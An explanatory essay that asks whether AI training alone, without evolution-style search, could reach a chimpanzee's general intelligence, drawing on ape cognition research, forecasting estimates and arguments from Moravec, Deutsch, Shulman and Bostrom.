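# Could training alone produce an AI with the general intelligence of a chimpanzee?

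## What the question asks

Chimpanzee-level general intelligence is the ability to perceive, act, learn and solve unfamiliar problems across about as wide a range of situations as a chimpanzee can, without language. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach it from the first animals with nervous systems, then only a few million more to get from the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees to humans. AI developers instead train a single artificial network, adjusting it step by step until it does well on the data or tasks they give it. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether training alone could produce a machine with this level of intelligence, or whether something like evolution's long search has to come first.

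Few people want an artificial chimpanzee for its own sake. The ape matters because it divides the road to human-level AI in two.

### From nothing to an ape, and from an ape to a human

If only a search on evolution's scale can produce an AI with a chimpanzee's general intelligence, then most of the computation needed for human-level AI goes into getting that far. By the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, evolutionary history involved about 10^17 times as much computation as one human childhood. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, they would need 28 years to cover a gap of that size. If training can instead reach the chimpanzee's level with something closer to a childhood's computation, those 28 years drop out of the forecast, leaving only the distance from ape to human. A machine with a chimpanzee's abilities would be nearly human-level if that distance is short,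 and a milestone still far from human level if it is long.

Cotra herself points out that if a lifetime's computation were enough to train a transformative model, somebody could probably have done it already. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, quotes this objection in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He starts from the premise that the brain's learning algorithm is of a fundamentally different type from a deep neural network's. If so, having enough computation would not have helped anyone who lacked the algorithm.

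The two steps divide up the difficulty, but a machine doesn't have to take them in order. Computers played chess and did hard sums long before robots could move through a forest. The division is still useful because it exposes a gap in one well-known argument that AI must be close.

### Deutsch's argument and the missing chimpanzee

In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch wrote an essay on why nobody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full generality of a human mind. In the abridged version carried by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that the missing ability is creating new explanations, and that only humans have it. He thinks apes copy useful behaviors from one another without understanding what the behaviors are for, and he would not grant them any general intelligence. He reasons that the information for the ability must therefore lie in the "relatively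 tiny number of differences" between human and chimpanzee DNA, and so AGI might need only one more idea, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone ever had.

People on LessWrong, a forum for arguments about AI and rationality, debated Deutsch's reasoning in late 2013 in the comments on *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. One participant found it incoherent, because a bigger brain may have been enough to let humans accumulate culture. The genetic difference would then amount to an instruction to grow more of the same, which is hardly the secret of intelligence. Another defended Deutsch, arguing that chimpanzees and humans seem to think with much the same algorithms, so AGI might not take much insight. Someone replied that AGI might indeed take little insight beyond what a chimpanzee takes, but "we have no idea about how to build a chimpanzee", and Deutsch's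 defender agreed at once.

A comment in another LessWrong thread on the essay, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, explains the logic. In its example, intelligence takes four ingredients. Chimpanzees have A, B and C, and humans also have D. The DNA comparison suggests that D is small, which would help someone trying to make chimpanzees cleverer by genetic engineering. But an engineer starting from nothing needs A, B and C as well. Similarly, ten lines of code may turn version 9 of a program into version 10, but they are useless to someone who hasn't written version 9.

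This defeats Deutsch's inference, but it doesn't establish how hard A, B and C are. Another commenter in the same thread went much further and supposed that AI lacked only the ape's abilities, so adding them to the programs of the time would produce strong AI. The DNA comparison doesn't support that either.

Not knowing how to build something matters less if a search can find it, as evolution produced chimpanzees without understanding them. Elsewhere in the 2013 comments on *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a participant guessed that the easiest path to AGI was to throw people and computing power at the problem, because evolution had succeeded with a jumble of specialized modules, some very general learning algorithms and a lot of computation. The participant did not expect this to work at the time, but thought it might well work with the computing power available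 35 years later. Someone replied that evolution had also needed a very complex environment that its creatures could act on. The discussion already contained both sides of the present dispute, with some complaining that nobody understands chimpanzee intelligence and others suspecting that nobody needs to understand it to produce it.

### What training does

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It combines input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, with its parameters to produce other numbers, such as a score for how likely the photograph is to show a leopard. A neural network is a model that does this through many layers of simple connected units. Before training, its parameters are mostly random, so its output is noise.

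Gradient descent is the usual way to improve them. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, that is, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each parameter then moves a little way downhill:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

A toy model with one parameter, w, predicts y by multiplying x by w. Suppose w starts at 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 6. The model outputs 2, an error of 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × x × (wx − y), which is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. A few more steps bring w close to 3, where the error is zero. Developers of large models repeat this process with many billions of parameters at once.

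In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the loss comes from text. The model receives a stretch of mostly human-written text and predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the text supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, which doesn't need right answers, the system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A rat learns to press a lever in a similar way. One weakness of reinforcement learning is that there is nothing to reinforce if the system never happens to earn a reward.

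Developers measure all this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each word-piece of training text. A model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 word-pieces of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

### The loop that designs learners and the learning inside one life

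An animal is the product of two nested processes. The inner loop is the learning an animal does during its life. The outer loop is evolution, the search that produced the learner. In each generation, many different genomes build animals, and the animals that reproduce pass on their genomes with variations. Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies. Biological inheritance passes on the genome, and with it the evolved prior, which is everything inborn that speeds up or steers an animal's learning, including its wiring, learning rules, drives and reflexes.

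It is not obvious whether AI training is more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime. Gradient descent resembles evolution in that it starts from very little and improves by small steps. Byrnes thinks a lifetime is the better comparison, and *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* explains why using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome matches the code for training and running the program, a lifetime of learning matches the training run, and the adult's thinking matches the trained player. Nothing in the example matches evolution, because engineers wrote the code.

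Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects to the evolutionary comparison because the two loops run at very different rates. As *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes it, each inner learner in evolution starts from scratch, goes through billions of learning steps before the outer loop takes one, and then dies. AI developers, by contrast, keep one set of parameters, and each step of gradient descent builds on the last.

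Both comparisons seem right about how the systems work, but they leave out where each one starts. A model begins training as a nearly random network, while a newborn chimpanzee's brain is already far from random. So a single training run has to supply what the chimpanzee would learn in its life and also whatever part of the evolved prior the engineers' code does not contain. Most of the dispute is about how large that second part is and how to get it most efficiently.

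### Three readings of "training alone"

"Alone" excludes evolution-style search, in which developers would produce many candidate learners, let each learn or act, and keep and vary the best over many generations. The word cannot mean "without designers", since somebody always writes the code. This leaves three possible readings.

On the strictest reading of "training alone", the model learns only from the kind of experience a young animal has: sights, sounds, touch, the results of its own movements, and perhaps a reward for food and a penalty for injury. It gets no text and no labels. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has this sort of learner in mind when he argues that AI should learn from experience as animals do.

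A looser reading allows any data, including human text. The argument for this reading is that text lets a machine skip problems that slowed evolution. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* gives the example of language: speakers gain nothing by putting rich ideas into sounds until listeners can understand them, and listeners gain nothing from that ability until speakers express such ideas. The essay tentatively suggests that these chicken-and-egg problems are why evolution took so long to produce human-like intelligence. A model surrounded by human language from the start avoids this delay, and the essay cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as early evidence. This argument is about human-like intelligence, and text helps less directly with an ape's abilities. It contains many descriptions of objects, bodies and places, but the people who wrote them already had an ape's grasp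 of such things and seldom explained it. Text is also indirectly a product of evolution, which is why the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can describe pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

The remaining reading allows developers to add a small amount of automated search to the training. A program might try a few hundred learning rules, network designs or reward schemes, train a model with each, and keep the best. This outer loop would be far smaller than evolution's.

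The same task can get a different answer under each reading. In a hypothetical case, food lies in a narrow tube, out of a robot's reach, and there is a stick on the ground. Getting the food takes ten correct movements in a row, and the untrained robot makes each one correctly one time in ten. It will then succeed about once in 10^10 attempts, or once in about 300 years at one attempt per second. Until it succeeds, it earns no reward and reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, so the robot fails under the experience-only reading.

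If the robot has a model pretrained on human text, it can produce the plan almost at once, because people have often written about poking things out of holes with sticks. Moving the arm well enough to carry out the plan is a separate problem. Another option is to leave text out and use an automated search to try two hundred reward schemes on the original robot. Suppose one scheme includes a small bonus for handling unfamiliar objects. The robot with that scheme picks up the stick, pushes it into whatever is around, and before long pushes out some food. An engineer could have written in the same bonus by hand, and then the success would count as experience only. A change that small can move a case from one reading to another, and a yes or no to the question in the title means little until the speaker has said which reading it answers.

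### The opposing positions

One side holds that the animal part of intelligence is the hardest to build. They argue that the evolved prior came from a very long search and that nobody knows how to write it down. They also consider success at chess or algebra poor evidence of progress toward it, as the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were already arguing around the end of the 1980s. *The missing link to AGI* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that machines do not yet have the common sense of a cat and asking, "So, why don't we start there?"

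The other side holds that an ordinary learner will reach a chimpanzee's general intelligence if it is large enough and trained on enough data. On this view, whatever evolution encoded in the genome was useful for predicting the world or acting in it, so gradient descent can find it, or something that does the same job, wherever that lowers the loss. Evolution would have taken hundreds of millions of years because its search was slow and wasteful, and researchers could train an AI with this intelligence without knowing how to design one.

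## What chimpanzees can do and what would count as matching them

Anyone who claims that training can or can't produce a chimpanzee's level of intelligence needs to say what that level is. The best account comes from comparative psychology, in which researchers give the same problems to different species. Nearly all of the experiments use small numbers of captive apes. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) brings together 262 datasets from 150 publications by one research center in Leipzig, all collected from only 81 apes.

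### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The broadest comparison is the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave its 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in sanctuaries and care centers, and to 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). None had taken the tests before. Ten tasks concern the physical world, such as keeping track of food hidden under a cup while an experimenter moves the cups. The remaining six are social, such as following someone's gaze.

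Chimpanzees and children both got about 68% of the physical trials right. On the social tasks the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. These averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward as its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding hidden food from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
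| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Following a gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The percentages need careful reading, because guessing gets half the trials right on tasks with two hiding places. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the score for using a stick compares toddlers with animals that had handled objects for several times as long.

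Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans differ from apes mainly in special skills for learning from and communicating with one another. They concede that humans may instead be better at grasping unseen causes of any kind, since the children also did better on the causal tasks that involved no handling of tools. On either account, a chimpanzee's abilities are uneven, so a machine could match its average and still be very bad at using a stick as a tool.

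A more serious weakness of the battery as a yardstick for machines is that other animals do well on it too. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These species may be about as clever as chimpanzees. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, argue that the intelligence of nonhuman vertebrates does not differ in kind, and that apparent gaps arise when a test suits one species better than another. Alternatively, the battery may miss whatever is special about chimpanzees. In either case, a machine that passed it would have shown no more than a raven has.

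### Memory, tools and waiting

In the most famous result in the field, a chimpanzee seems to outperform people on a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes three chimpanzee mothers and their young, who learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too little time to look around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the displays got shorter, while a young chimpanzee named Ayumu stayed at about 79% correct.

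Ayumu had been practicing with numerals since he was four, though, while each student had only one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched him after practice, so the claim that young chimpanzees have better memories than adult humans doesn't hold up. Still, it is remarkable that a chimpanzee can take in five symbols and their positions at a glance. Other researchers, writing in The Conversation, describe a task in which chimpanzees had to search boxes without returning to any they had already tried. The best performers kept track of at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee kept track of more than seven.

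Chimpanzees also stand out for their use of tools. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys together account for 96% of the recorded cases among primates. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* based games for children on what great apes do in the wild, such as probing termite nests with sticks and cracking nuts with stones. Animals seem to learn much of what they need to know for tool use by playing with things. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* cites studies of various mammals and birds in which the individuals or species that handled objects more were also better at solving problems.

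Planning is harder to test. It requires, among other things, the ability to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (Bohn, Eckert and colleagues, 2023), apes could take one food pellet immediately or two after 20 seconds. Waiting shows self-control, but it doesn't show that an ape can foresee a need and prepare for it. Self-control may matter for solving problems in general. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016), Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved more problems than Bornean ones and were also more cautious and better at holding back.

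### Weighing evidence and tracking what others know

Chimpanzees can also change their minds for good reasons. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, hid food in one of two places at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one place and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and could choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees switched much more often when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of this line of work, gives the number of animals as 15 and reports the same pattern in two experiments, each with less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance.

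An animal could produce this pattern by going wherever the best clue points, without any idea of why it believed what it did. A further experiment with 22 chimpanzees makes that explanation less likely. A chimpanzee chose a place where it saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed that the food was only a picture of an apple. The chimpanzees switched to the other place more often than when the original evidence proved sound, although no new clue pointed there. The same thing happened when the clue was a rattling noise that turned out to come from a stone.

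Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it is very hard to explain this without some notion of reflection (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved, agreed but left open what form the reflection takes in an animal without language. Chimpanzees also seem to know when they are guessing. Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose a cup, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead (*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*). The chimpanzees took the offer more often when they hadn't seen where the food went.

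Evidence that apes track what others know has built up over 25 years. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, concludes that they understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others and use this when competing with them. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee chose a hiding place and then watched a competitor choose the opposite one. The chimpanzee changed its choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did. The statistical support is much weaker here, since a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Competition may help explain why apes do better in these studies than on the social half of the test battery, where a friendly human tries to show them something.

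Small changes in procedure can greatly change an ape's score. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* compares its apes with chimpanzees tested earlier on a similar task. The earlier group switched to another pair of cups in 85% of the trials where switching was right and in 52% of those where staying was right. The newer group switched in 69% and 60%, so it barely distinguished the two cases. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the two groups had different amounts of experience with such tests.

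### Whether apes have a general factor of intelligence

So far we have treated these skills as separate. To study whether one ability lies behind them, psychologists use a statistical quantity called g. They give many individuals a battery of tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for scores that rise and fall exactly together. In humans almost all the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The simplest way to calculate g is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between individuals.

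Suppose there are five tests and each pair correlates at r. The best weighted sum then captures this share of the total variation:

share = (1 + 4r) / 5

If r is 0.25, the share is 40%, which *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives as a typical figure for g. If r is 0, the share is still 20%, because each of the five tests supplies a fifth of the variation. The calculation therefore always produces a leading factor, even from unrelated tests, and in a small sample chance correlations make that factor larger.

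In *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Intelligence is Heritable*, Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer (2014) found a g factor among 99 chimpanzees. Individual tests correlated with it at between 0.05 and 0.72, so some were almost unrelated to it. Other analyses found more than one factor. According to *A Modular Mind?*, Herrmann's team analyzed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 tasks, and a single factor could not account for the chimpanzees' results. Instead, the team found one factor for spatial tasks and another for everything else. The children's results had separate spatial, physical and social factors.

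Most studies test each ape only once, which makes it hard to tell lasting ability from a temporarily good performance. Bohn and colleagues tested 43 apes, 24 of them chimpanzees, every two weeks for a year and a half. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for more than three quarters of the variation that was not measurement error. Apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, but this was largely unrelated to how well they followed a gaze. The researchers think it would be premature to infer a shared ability, since some apes may be more attentive or motivated. A newer study, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), followed 48 apes for 18 months and, according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, found no correlation between performance on different social tasks.

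Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that applying factor analysis incorrectly can produce spurious results. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues examined several tests that are all supposed to measure one ability, how well an animal can hold back an impulse, and found no clear sign that they measure the same thing.

Comparisons between species instead test whether species that are good at one thing are also good at others. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that the primate species that innovate most also use the most tools and learn the most from one another. A common mental ability need not be the cause, since species with nimble hands might invent more and use more tools because of their hands. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* points out that correlations across species can be spurious,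 so it examines differences between individuals of one species, a small monkey called the cotton-top tamarin.

The dispute over g in apes matters less than it seems to for judging a machine. Researchers have reported g-like factors in mice and dogs, and Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) reported one in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, so having one doesn't set apes apart. And as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out, g describes how the members of a population differ, not how general any one of them is. A single robot therefore can't have a g factor, but a thousand feeble robots could have a strong one if the slightly more capable ones did better at everything. People who ask whether an AI has a chimpanzee's general intelligence want to know how wide a range of problems it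 can handle, which g doesn't measure.

### Three ways to match a chimpanzee, tried on a puzzle box

If an experimenter puts food in a box behind a thin barrier and leaves sticks nearby, a chimpanzee that has never seen such a box can get the food by poking a stick through the barrier. "Matching the chimpanzee" at this could mean at least three things.

*Passing the same laboratory tasks.* The experimenter gives the chimpanzees and the robot the same box and the same two-minute limit, then counts how many succeed. This test is easy to run, and the results are easy to compare. But a robot might pass because it had practiced on a million simulated copies of the box. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance, meaning the score on a particular test, from capability, meaning whatever in the system produced the score. To infer capability from performance, the experimenter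 has to vary the box. If the robot fails when the barrier is thicker or the stick is another color, it had learned only about the original box. Sticks that are too short would also be a good test, since a subject that understands the problem should leave them on the ground.

*Living competently in a body in a changing world.* Now the box stands in a large enclosure and nobody resets it. The machine has to notice that the box might contain something useful, find a stick, replace it if it breaks, and give up if the effort isn't worth it. Other animals may take the food, and overnight rain may soften the barrier or make the ground slippery. Opening the box is only one part of the test, which measures how well the machine keeps itself supplied and undamaged over weeks without human help.

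This criterion comes closest to what chimpanzees actually do, but it tests a robot's hardware as well as its intelligence. A robot with weak fingers may fail however clever its software is. To check for this, a person could control the same robot, using only its cameras and motors. If the person can get the food and the software can't, weak fingers don't explain the software's failure.

*Learning new tasks as quickly as an ape.* The experimenter counts how many attempts the subject needs before it opens the box reliably, then repeats the count with a box that has a latch, one with a sliding door, and so on. If a chimpanzee typically needs 15 attempts at a new box and a robot needs 15,000, the robot fails this criterion even though it eventually opens every box.

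The count of attempts starts when the chimpanzee and the machine each first encounter the new box. The chimpanzee's years of handling sticks don't give it an unfair advantage, because the machine has had its training too. What it takes to produce such a learner is a separate question. A machine that took a billion simulated years to train would still match the chimpanzee if it then learned new boxes in 15 attempts.

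Apes learn different tasks at different speeds. Ayumu needed long training with numerals. The apes that Bohn and colleagues tested went through hundreds of trials of the same few tasks, with rewards for right answers in most of them. As a group they showed no steady improvement, though a few individuals, mostly chimpanzees, suddenly got better at one task about three quarters of the way through the study. A machine could learn numerals in seconds, and so beat apes on average, but still need thousands of attempts to learn to open a latch. So the comparison has to go task by task and include plenty of the tasks that apes learn fast.

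A system can meet any of these criteria while failing others. Ordinary software with access to the screen could do Ayumu's numeral task perfectly at 210 milliseconds but would be useless in a forest. A robot might get by in an enclosure for months on well-practiced routines without ever learning to open a new kind of box. Another system might learn to open new boxes in a simulator as fast as any ape but fail when its camera gets muddy. Chimpanzees' abilities are uneven too. The animals that copied a demonstrated solution only 10% of the time were healthy adults and juveniles living capably in social groups.

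Chimpanzee-level general intelligence means coping with unfamiliar problems, so it depends most on learning speed, provided that the problems are varied and the system has to perceive and act for itself. A realistic simulation could replace the physical world in many tests. Laboratory tasks are still useful samples of such problems, as long as the developers haven't trained the system on them or on close copies.

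### Why written tests can't settle it

It is much easier to describe the puzzle box in words and ask a language model what to do. An answer such as "push a stick through the barrier" shows some knowledge of sticks and barriers. But the description supplies much of what a chimpanzee has to work out for itself. Whoever wrote it picked out the box, the barrier and the sticks from everything else in view, and mentioned the sticks because they matter. The model doesn't have to judge by eye whether a stick is long enough, or feel the barrier start to give. The experiment may also be in the model's training data, since psychologists have published these tasks and their solutions for decades.

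Failing a written test also proves little about an animal's abilities. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test designed for humans. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Similarly, a system that controls a robot well might be unable to put its knowledge into words. A chimpanzee can't take the written version of the puzzle box, so there is no chimpanzee score to compare with the language model's.

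## What the evolutionary record says about the difficulty of animal intelligence

Moravec and Brooks thought the abilities humans share with other animals were the hardest part of intelligence to build because they had taken so long to evolve. Nervous systems have existed for more than half a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. If abilities that took longer to evolve are harder to build, engineers should find good vision harder to build than mathematical reasoning.

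### The argument from time

The best-known version of the evolutionary argument comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Moravec writes that the brain's sensory and motor regions hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Natural selection had time to refine those regions, so people see and walk without effort and assume that both are simple. Reasoning evolved recently and humans still do it badly, which on this view is the only reason it feels hard.

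Moravec had seen this contrast in his own work. In 1977, a chess program won the Minnesota Open against expert players. At about the same time, he was working with the Stanford Cart, a robot that steered by television camera. Moravec (1984) recalls in *Robots That Rove* that the Cart moved a meter at a time and needed about 15 minutes of computing before each move. Crossing a large room took five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. According to his later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, people use tens of billions of neurons to do arithmetic at about one digit per second, but the same brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits would outperform the early computers by a factor of a million.

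In a 1991 essay, Brooks drew the same conclusion from evolution's timetable. Animals that could move about and sense their surroundings took far longer to evolve than language and expert knowledge took to follow, so he thought reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can act and react. He built robots with no internal model of the world. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his remark that, to a large extent, "the state of the world determines the action of the Creature". Sutton still held a similar view in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he suggested that understanding a squirrel would bring researchers almost all the way to human-level AI.

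### Why a long time need not mean a hard problem

Narayanan doubts that the pattern is real. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and he thinks AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, or the reverse, such as searching the web. In his view, they ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting which songs will be hits. Leaving those out makes it seem that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa, whether or not that is true of tasks in general.

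He also points to computer vision, once a standard example of an ancient skill that machines couldn't match. Around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognizing objects, using ideas mostly from the 1980s that graphics chips had made practical. Recognizing objects is only part of animal vision, but nobody could have predicted from the age of the skill that this part was about to become easy for machines.

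Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tries to repair the evolutionary explanation. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, so a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for computers. Erdil adds that the skill must also have mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction, as seeing and moving did. Communicating well brought an animal little benefit while others of its species did it badly. This is a better explanation, but it concerns how refined an animal's skill has become. It explains why a skill is hard to match in speed or efficiency, but not how hard it is to reach a useful level by a cruder method.

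Much of evolution's time also went to things other than improving intelligence. In the main paper on this subject, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom give several reasons. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often works against them. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. A great deal of selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, which have nothing to do with thinking.

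The delay before animals appeared had even less to do with brains. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), the air held at most a trace of oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history. Oxygen did not reliably reach a level that humans could live on until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through that history. Scientists still debate whether the first animals also had to wait for oxygen to rise, since simple animals may need less than 1% of today's level. Later animals may have had to wait for an ecological niche to open. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years, and the largest-brained mammals appeared only after most of the dinosaurs had died out.

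A long interval can separate two easy developments. A short interval seems to be better evidence of how hard a development was, since anything that evolved in 100,000 years can't have needed longer, though it may have evolved that quickly by luck, and people are badly placed to notice luck that their own existence depends on.

### The argument from feasibility

People often use the same history to argue that AI is within reach. Moravec (1976) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly hard. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane. He thought AI mainly needed about a million times more computing power, which engineers could provide in ten years.

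John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was not persuaded. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he warned that the field's ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. An existence proof shows that some method works, but nobody may have thought of that method yet.

Moravec's two arguments are compatible. Evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard animal intelligence can be, and the long timetable suggests that the limit is high. Shulman and Bostrom set out the steps of the optimistic argument roughly as follows:

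1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, then it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. Engineers will probably manage before long anything that is not extremely hard for them.

The argument works equally well with "chimpanzee" in place of "human". Step 3 has some support, because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilization. Shulman and Bostrom find the problem in step 2, even though it looks almost too obvious to question.

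### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it isn't. Intelligence is different because only intelligent beings ask how hard it is to evolve. Even if it arose on just one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who asked would be living on a planet where it had arisen. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist.

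Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all actual observers, or from some relevant group of them. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers like them.

The difference shows up in a simple model. Suppose that there are 1,000 planets with life, and that each has two separate branches of animals, one on land and one in the sea. Wherever the land branch becomes as clever as apes, a civilization eventually follows. The sea branch never produces one, however clever it gets. A scientist on one of these planets starts out undecided between two theories:

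| | Animal intelligence is easy | Animal intelligence is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where the land branch becomes clever | 500 | 1 |
| Civilizations | 500 | 1 |
| Civilizations that find clever land animals in their own ancestry | All | All |
| Chance that a civilization also finds clever animals in its sea | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The scientist first considers only the clever animals in her own ancestry. Under the self-sampling assumption, with civilized beings as the relevant group, these animals don't favor either theory. Every observer has such ancestors on both theories, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds of the easy theory increase 500-fold because it implies 500 times as many civilizations like hers, and its probability rises from 50% to 99.8%.

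Shulman and Bostrom use a much smaller figure for the hard case, and with it almost no evidence could overturn the self-indication assumption's conclusion that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. They note that even if the biological evidence favored the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one, people who use the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is wrong. The assumption also makes them certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially give that idea any definite probability above zero. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but people who think estimates of how hard it is to evolve a brain should depend on facts about brains will want other evidence.

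### Clever animals outside our own ancestry

The bottom row of the table provides some evidence. No observer needed clever sea animals in order to exist, so finding them is informative even under the self-sampling assumption. The discovery is 500 times as likely if the easy theory is true, which raises the scientist's confidence in that theory to 99.8% without any appeal to the number of observers.

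On Earth, octopuses come closest to this case. Shulman and Bostrom put the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Since then octopuses have evolved large brains of their own. Moravec describes a film in which divers give an octopus a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus probes the bowl several times, returning to its lair between attempts, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

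The ancestors of crows and ravens split from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Ravens did about as well as great apes on the test battery that Herrmann's team designed. Birds and mammals also seem to have evolved the neural pathways behind intelligence independently, yet with surprisingly similar circuits, according to studies in Science covered in a Quanta Magazine report that Mind Matters (2025) quotes.

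The elephant line split from ours about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that found elephants comparable to great apes, based on their tool use, sense of number, empathy and ability to recognize themselves in mirrors. Moravec adds anecdotal evidence that domestic elephants stuffed mud into the bells around their necks before stealing bananas from a plantation at night.

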